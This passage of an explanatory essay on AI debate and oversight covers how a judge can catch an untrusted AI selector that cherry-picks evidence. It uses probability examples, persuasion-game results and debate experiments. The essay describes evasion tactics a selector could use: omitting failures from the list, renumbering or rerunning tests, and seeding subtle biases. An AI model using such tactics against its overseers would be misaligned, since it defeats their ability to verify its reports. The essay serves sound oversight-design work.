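The hidden-story experiments couldn't reveal this failure because they always assigned one debater the right answer, which gave that debater a reason to show the evidence for it. The 2026 image experiment came closer, because one of its scoring rules gave neither player a reason to show useful cells. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes a related danger, in which the best strategy for both sides is to make arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. Its researchers hoped judges would remain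 uncertain in that case, but even in their ordinary human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *FindTheFlaws* that harder questions may reduce the advantage of telling the truth, so that debaters on both sides start to make dubious claims. The judge's accuracy can't show this, since a judge can reject a bad answer for a bad reason. They therefore collected solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with the actual errors marked by experts. One set contains arguments that give the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify what is wrong with it. An experimenter can use such material to check whether an opponent has found the real flaw or merely a persuasive objection. An operator could run a similar test with documents by putting decisive passages in some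 test records, including passages that hurt both sides, and counting how often either side shows them to the judge.

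## Letting the judge look beyond the excerpt

An opponent can show the judge what the selector left out, but only if the opponent finds it and gains by showing it. A judge with its own access to the record doesn't depend on either condition. It can read the text around a quotation, ask factual questions about the record, draw parts of it at random, or read all of it. These options differ in cost and in the omissions they catch:

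| Access | What the judge has to read | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text around each quotation | About a paragraph per quotation | A missing qualification, a retraction in the next sentence | Anything elsewhere in the record |
| Factual questions | A short answer per question | Facts the judge thinks of asking about | Facts it doesn't think of, and errors in the answers |
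| Random parts | A few pages, however long the record is | Unfavourable material that is common in the record | A single decisive page |
| The whole record | Everything | Any omission by the selector | The judge's own misreadings |

Reviewing the same excerpt again is no substitute for any of them. In one of the rumour experiments by Hu and colleagues, six posts about a siege in a Sydney café reported hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people. Three of five reader models accepted the claim that there were 13 hostages. So did another model that reviewed all five readers' reports, with only the same six posts to check them against. A program that looked for direct support in any single post raised the accuracy of readers' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. Such a program can detect unsupported conclusions, but it can't restore evidence that a selector removed.

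*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a theoretical paper, measures a judge's work as the smallest number of bits of a debate transcript that the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that debate needs very few. That count covers only what the debaters wrote, so any reading of the record itself adds to the judge's work.

### The text around a quotation

The easiest step is to show the judge the passage each quotation came from. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compares systems whose answers range from raw search snippets to freely written prose. The researchers point out that readers checking a word-for-word quotation only have to confirm that it means the same thing in its original context. If the system has reworded its sources, readers must check the rewording too. People took up to three times as long to verify the more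 freely written answers. In the researchers' own quoting system, the average quotation had 14.5 words and came from a snippet of about 1,000 characters, so reading the context meant reading roughly ten times as much text.

That is a small burden if it shows the judge that a patient "denies" the chest pain in the quotation. Software should fetch the passage, because if the judge has to ask the selector for it, as human judges did in the debate experiments, the selector may supply a different true passage instead. But context doesn't help with the four passing test reports, because the judge already has each of them in full and is missing the other 16 reports.

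### Reports that the judge picks

Suppose that the judge draws three numbers from 1 to 20 at random and reads those reports. If the file contains 12 passes and 8 failures, the probability that all three are passes is

(12/20) × (11/19) × (10/18) = 0.19

The draw therefore has a 0.81 probability of including at least one failure. For a typical safe system, whose file has 18 passes and 2 failures, the probability is 0.28. The last column of the next table shows how often the judge is right if half of all systems are safe and the judge uses only the random reports, in the best possible way.

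| Reports drawn | Chance of finding a failure if there are 8 | Chance of finding a failure if there are 2 | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 95% |

Because nobody chose these reports for their content, the judge can apply Bayes' rule to them directly. Three passes raise its confidence in "safe" from 50% to 77%, while two passes and a failure lower it to 36%. The judge does a little better by skipping the four reports it has already seen. If those were all passes, the 8 failures are among the 16 unread reports, and three draws from the unread reports find at least one failure with probability 0.90. Three passes from these draws would leave the judge 84% confident, the same figure a trusting judge wrongly reaches from the selector's four passes.

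Random draws are less efficient than a good opponent. The judge is right 85% of the time with eight random reports, compared with about 93% with four reports from the selector and up to four from an opponent who knew the whole file. But random draws work without an opponent. They also work against a selector that cherry-picks in only one file out of 100, because they test the file the judge is deciding on. A study of the selector's past choices would probably miss such rare cherry-picking.

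The judge, or software that the operator controls, has to make the draw. A file with 12 passes contains 220 sets of three passes, and a selector could present any of them as a random sample. The judge could have drawn the same three pages itself, but coming from the selector they would be almost no evidence about the file, since a selector can find three passes in practically every file.

The judge also needs a complete list of the reports to draw from. If the selector compiles the list, it can leave off seven of the eight failures. Three draws from the remaining 13 reports will find the last failure only 23% of the time, so the bad file will look slightly cleaner than a typical safe one. The list must also be fixed before the draw. A selector that can rerun tests might add 20 more passes, which would cut the chance of finding a failure from 81% to 50%. A selector that can renumber the reports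 after hearing the judge's numbers could make sure all three draws are passes. An operator can prevent all this by numbering and storing the reports before the selector receives them, and by drawing the numbers only after the selector has finished.

Even a perfectly random draw will usually miss a single decisive document. If the file also holds the memo about faulty test equipment, three draws from the 21 documents will include it one time in seven. In a record of 300 pages, ten random pages include a particular page 3% of the time, and the judge would have to read 285 pages to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random reading is a good way to estimate how common something is, so it works much better for a file of similar reports than for several years of letters, in which one sentence may settle the question.

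### A claim first, then a random check

A random check can tell the judge more if the selector has to commit itself beforehand. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) worked out how a listener should use a single check. In their model, a speaker knows two facts and wants the listener to accept a request whatever the facts are. The listener wants to accept only if the facts justify it. The speaker may say anything, true or false, and the listener can then check one fact. Before the conversation, the listener chooses a rule for which fact to check after each possible message and whether to accept. The best rule leads to the fewest wrong decisions when the speaker exploits it as well as possible.

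One of their examples is an employer who wants to hire an applicant only if he did well in both of his previous jobs, but who has time to interview only one former employer. Consider three applicants, of whom one did well in both jobs, one only in the first job and one only in the second. The employer can respond to the good applicant's claim in three ways:

- If she rejects it, she turns away someone she should have hired.
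- If she checks the first job, the applicant who did well only there can make the same claim and be hired.
- If she checks the second job, the applicant who did well only in that one can do so.

Every response leads to a mistake in at least one of the three cases, so under any rule the three probabilities of a mistake must add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the three cases form an L when the two facts are the axes of a grid. They proved that the best rule minimises the total probability of a mistake subject to all constraints of this kind, so finding it is a linear programming problem.

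The best rule is simple to follow. The speaker states both facts, and the listener rejects the request if those facts wouldn't justify it even if true. Otherwise, depending on the claim, she checks one particular fact, tosses a fair coin to decide which fact to check, rejects outright, or tosses the coin to decide between rejecting and checking one particular fact. She accepts only if the check confirms what the speaker said. With two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. It is also an equilibrium of the game in which the listener can't commit to a rule in advance, so if she expects the speaker to follow his strategy, she has no reason to abandon hers after hearing his claim.

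Choosing at random what to check helps when the speaker could otherwise steer the check. Suppose there are three tests, each equally likely to have passed or failed, and the listener should accept if at least two passed. She can look at only one result. The best rule that doesn't use chance is to accept if the speaker can show a pass on test 1 or test 2. This rule is wrong in two of the eight possible cases, those in which only test 1 or only test 2 passed. Under the best random rule, the speaker names two tests that he says passed, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which one to look at. A speaker with at least two passes always succeeds. A speaker with only one pass has to name a failed test as well, so the listener catches him half the time. Three of the eight cases have exactly one pass, so this rule makes 1.5 mistakes on average instead of two, which lowers the error rate from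 25% to 18.75%.

The gain can be larger when a single fact is uninformative by itself. A lawyer claims that two witnesses contradicted each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one of them. The lawyer has to state what each witness said. If they gave the same account, one of his statements must be false, and he doesn't know which witness the judge will check. If each witness could have given any of ten accounts with equal probability, the best fixed rule is wrong in nine of the 100 combinations, while a random check is wrong in five.

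Checking a fact at random doesn't help when a high value is itself strong evidence. Suppose each of two facts is a score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and the listener should accept if the two add up to at least 1. A random check is then wrong a quarter of the time, no better than ignoring the speaker and accepting if the first score is at least one half. Requiring the speaker to show a score of at least two-thirds is wrong only a sixth of the time, and no other rule does better. This works even though the speaker chooses which score to show, because in many cases where the claim is false, neither score is that high.

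The judge can check the selector's numbered list of 16 supposed passes in the same way, by drawing reports from it at random. Without a list, a failure is ambiguous, because 28% of three-report draws from a typical safe file include one. A truthful list contains no failures, so one failure refutes it. If the selector always wants the verdict "safe" and fills out its list with failures when it has too few passes, three draws from the list give the right verdict 78% of the time. Five draws give it 86% of the time and ten draws 93%, compared with 79% and 88% respectively for random draws without a list. Random draws can therefore replace the opponent who challenged false entries, and they don't require anyone to be diligent or hostile.

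### When one check reveals everything

A single random check can sometimes reveal both facts exactly. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) describes a firm that can test a programmer's mathematics or coding, but not both. The firm asks the candidate what share of his total skill is mathematics and uses his answer as the probability of giving him the mathematics test. Suppose he would score 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding, and he truthfully answers 75%. If he takes the mathematics test and scores 0.6, the firm can calculate that his coding score is 0.2. If he takes the coding test instead, the firm can calculate his mathematics score in the same way.

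He can't improve his average result by lying. If he says 50%, the firm will estimate his total at 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.4 after a coding test, which average 0.8, his true total. But this removes the incentive to lie only if he cares about the average estimate. If he needs a total of 1.0 to be hired, he will never be hired if he tells the truth, but he will be hired half the time if he lies. Carroll and Egorov proved more generally that full learning is impossible when strengths in different areas reinforce each other in the candidate's payoff. A selector whose goal is a "safe" verdict resembles the candidate who needs 1.0, so its judge will probably learn less than this firm does.

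### Who controls the check in practice

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested a version of the Glazer and Rubinstein model on 192 people. A sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one of the cards and had to accept good hands, which added up to at least 11, and reject the rest. The receiver chose which card to see in half of the sessions, and the sender chose in the other half.

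Senders who could choose which card to show nearly always showed the higher one and often exaggerated the value of the other. Receivers accepted 68% of the bad hands that contained a card of 7 or more when the sender chose the card, but only 44% when they chose it themselves. However, receivers who chose the card accepted more of the bad hands without a high card, 23% compared with 14% when the sender chose. Overall, receivers made the right decision about equally often, 78% of the time when they chose and 77% when the sender did.

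This doesn't show that a selector can safely choose which test reports to show. The card game is like the example with scores, in which a high value is evidence even if an interested party picked it. A sender whose best card is a 5 reveals that by showing it, whereas a selector with a bad file can still show four passes. Receivers also used their control poorly, looking at the card with the higher claimed value only 65% of the time. Against senders who behaved as these did, a receiver would have been right 85% of the time by always checking the higher claim and accepting only if it was true, at least 7, and part of a claimed good hand.

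Checks can also change what the other party provides. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models a sender who wants acceptance and pays to inform an audience whose members can pay to learn the truth. When checking becomes cheaper, more of the people who would have said no will discover good news on their own, so the sender may spend less on informing them. In one range of costs, the sender stops disclosing anything, and people check more often but end up less well informed and worse off. The result doesn't carry over directly, because this sender decides what to investigate before knowing the answer, whereas a selector has already read the file. But it gives an operator a reason to measure how often verdicts are right as well as how often the judge checks.

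### Questions about the record

A judge can also ask about the record without reading any of it. An experiment from April 2026 tested whether a few such questions improve a judge's decisions. It used page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times. The judge had not seen the descriptions, but it could ask another copy of the model with access to the text whether the text supported an assertion, and get the reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The larger judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, and the smaller one was the much weaker Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often each judge chose the wrong answer.

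| Questions allowed | Debates | Larger judge wrong | Smaller judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 318 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 318 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 318 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 318 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 39 | 0% | not tested |

With two questions, the larger judge was wrong in 30 debates instead of six. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them, and found two causes.

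About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading answer. In these cases, the judge asked about a statement by the honest debater that was true, or close to true, and the answering model replied that it was false. For example, the judge once asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed", but the model replied "no". The judge then counted this answer against the honest debater. Better instructions for the answering model might prevent some of these errors.

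The other cause accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes and would remain even if every answer were perfect. The dishonest debater made a true but irrelevant statement, the judge asked about it, and the answering model confirmed it. The judge then treated the confirmation as support for the wrong answer. A confirmed statement should count as support for one answer only if it would be less likely to be true if the other answer were right. If a selector says that report 7 is a pass and the judge verifies this, the check shows almost nothing about safety, because passes are common in bad files too. It can still look like progress, because the judge now has a checked fact on one side and none on the other.

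The judge would learn far more by asking how many of the 20 reports are failures. A correct answer of eight would put its confidence in "safe" at 0.2%, and a correct answer of two would put it at 99%. This question takes no more effort than the one the selector's claims suggested, but the judge has to come up with it on its own.

The perfect score with 20 questions is encouraging, but it comes from only 39 debates. If the true error rate were still 5.3%, 39 debates without a mistake would happen about 12% of the time. If it were 1.9%, the rate with no questions, this would happen about 47% of the time, so the result can't show that 20 questions are better than none. The larger judge was also so accurate without questions that asking them could hardly have helped. The experiment is good evidence of how a few checks can mislead a judge, and weaker evidence that a few checks do more harm than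 good when the arguments alone leave the judge uncertain.

If the judge questions the selector itself, the selector's replies can influence what the judge asks next. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a mathematical guarantee must therefore hold after every course the conversation might have taken. Requiring accurate replies doesn't remove this influence, since the selector may have several accurate replies to choose from. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows in a formal model that a debater can still win while introducing small biases, each within the required accuracy, that convey more and more about a hidden matter as the rounds accumulate. It proposes comparing reports over several rounds to reveal a persistent bias. Having an independent model answer the judge avoids most of this, but somebody has to trust that model and give it the whole record.

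### Deciding before anyone selects

If a trusted judge can read everything, the operator can reverse the order of the work. Jacovi and Goldberg call this arrangement predict-select-verify:

1. The judge reads the whole record and gives a verdict.
2. The selector looks for an excerpt that supports this verdict.
3. The judge reads the excerpt alone, and the excerpt counts only if the judge gives the same verdict again.

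For the file with 12 passes and 8 failures, the judge says "unsafe" in the first step. If the selector then offers four passes, it fails the last step, because the judge would say "safe" based on those alone. It would succeed by offering four failures. For a file with 18 passes and 2 failures, the judge says "safe" in the first step, so four passes are an acceptable excerpt. They are still one-sided, but they can't have caused the verdict. Hidden codes and dominant selectors lose their purpose for the same reason.

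The arrangement also avoids a loss of accuracy that is common when the judge sees only an excerpt. In results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected for IMDB film reviews, three classifiers whose judge saw only an excerpt made 13% to 22% more errors than comparable classifiers that read the full text.

The excerpt is still evidence for the verdict, not a summary of the record. Someone who sees only the four passes can't tell whether the file is good and has to rely on the judge having read the other 16 reports.

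Zheng and colleagues prefer that an impartial selector collect the evidence before the verdict. That is reasonable for explaining how the judge thinks, but nobody can confirm that an untrusted selector is impartial. They also worry that answers to texts with blanked-out words may be arbitrary. This worry applies to the last step, and arbitrary answers would make that step worthless as a check. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by using a model first trained to fill in blanked-out words, and by including randomly masked texts in its later training.

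Predict-select-verify needs a judge that can read and understand the whole record, and many pipelines use a selector because they have no such judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that even an expert would find it very difficult to evaluate the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly. A weaker trusted model that reviews parts of a stronger model's work faces the same problem.

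An operator who can't have every file read in full may still be able to have some read. Suppose a pipeline produces verdicts on 1,000 files, and a trusted judge then reads 50 of them in full, chosen at random after the selector has finished. If the excerpts led to a wrong verdict in 5% of the files, the sample will include at least one of those files with probability 0.93. At 1%, the probability is only 0.40. In both cases, the other 950 verdicts still rest on excerpts the selector chose.
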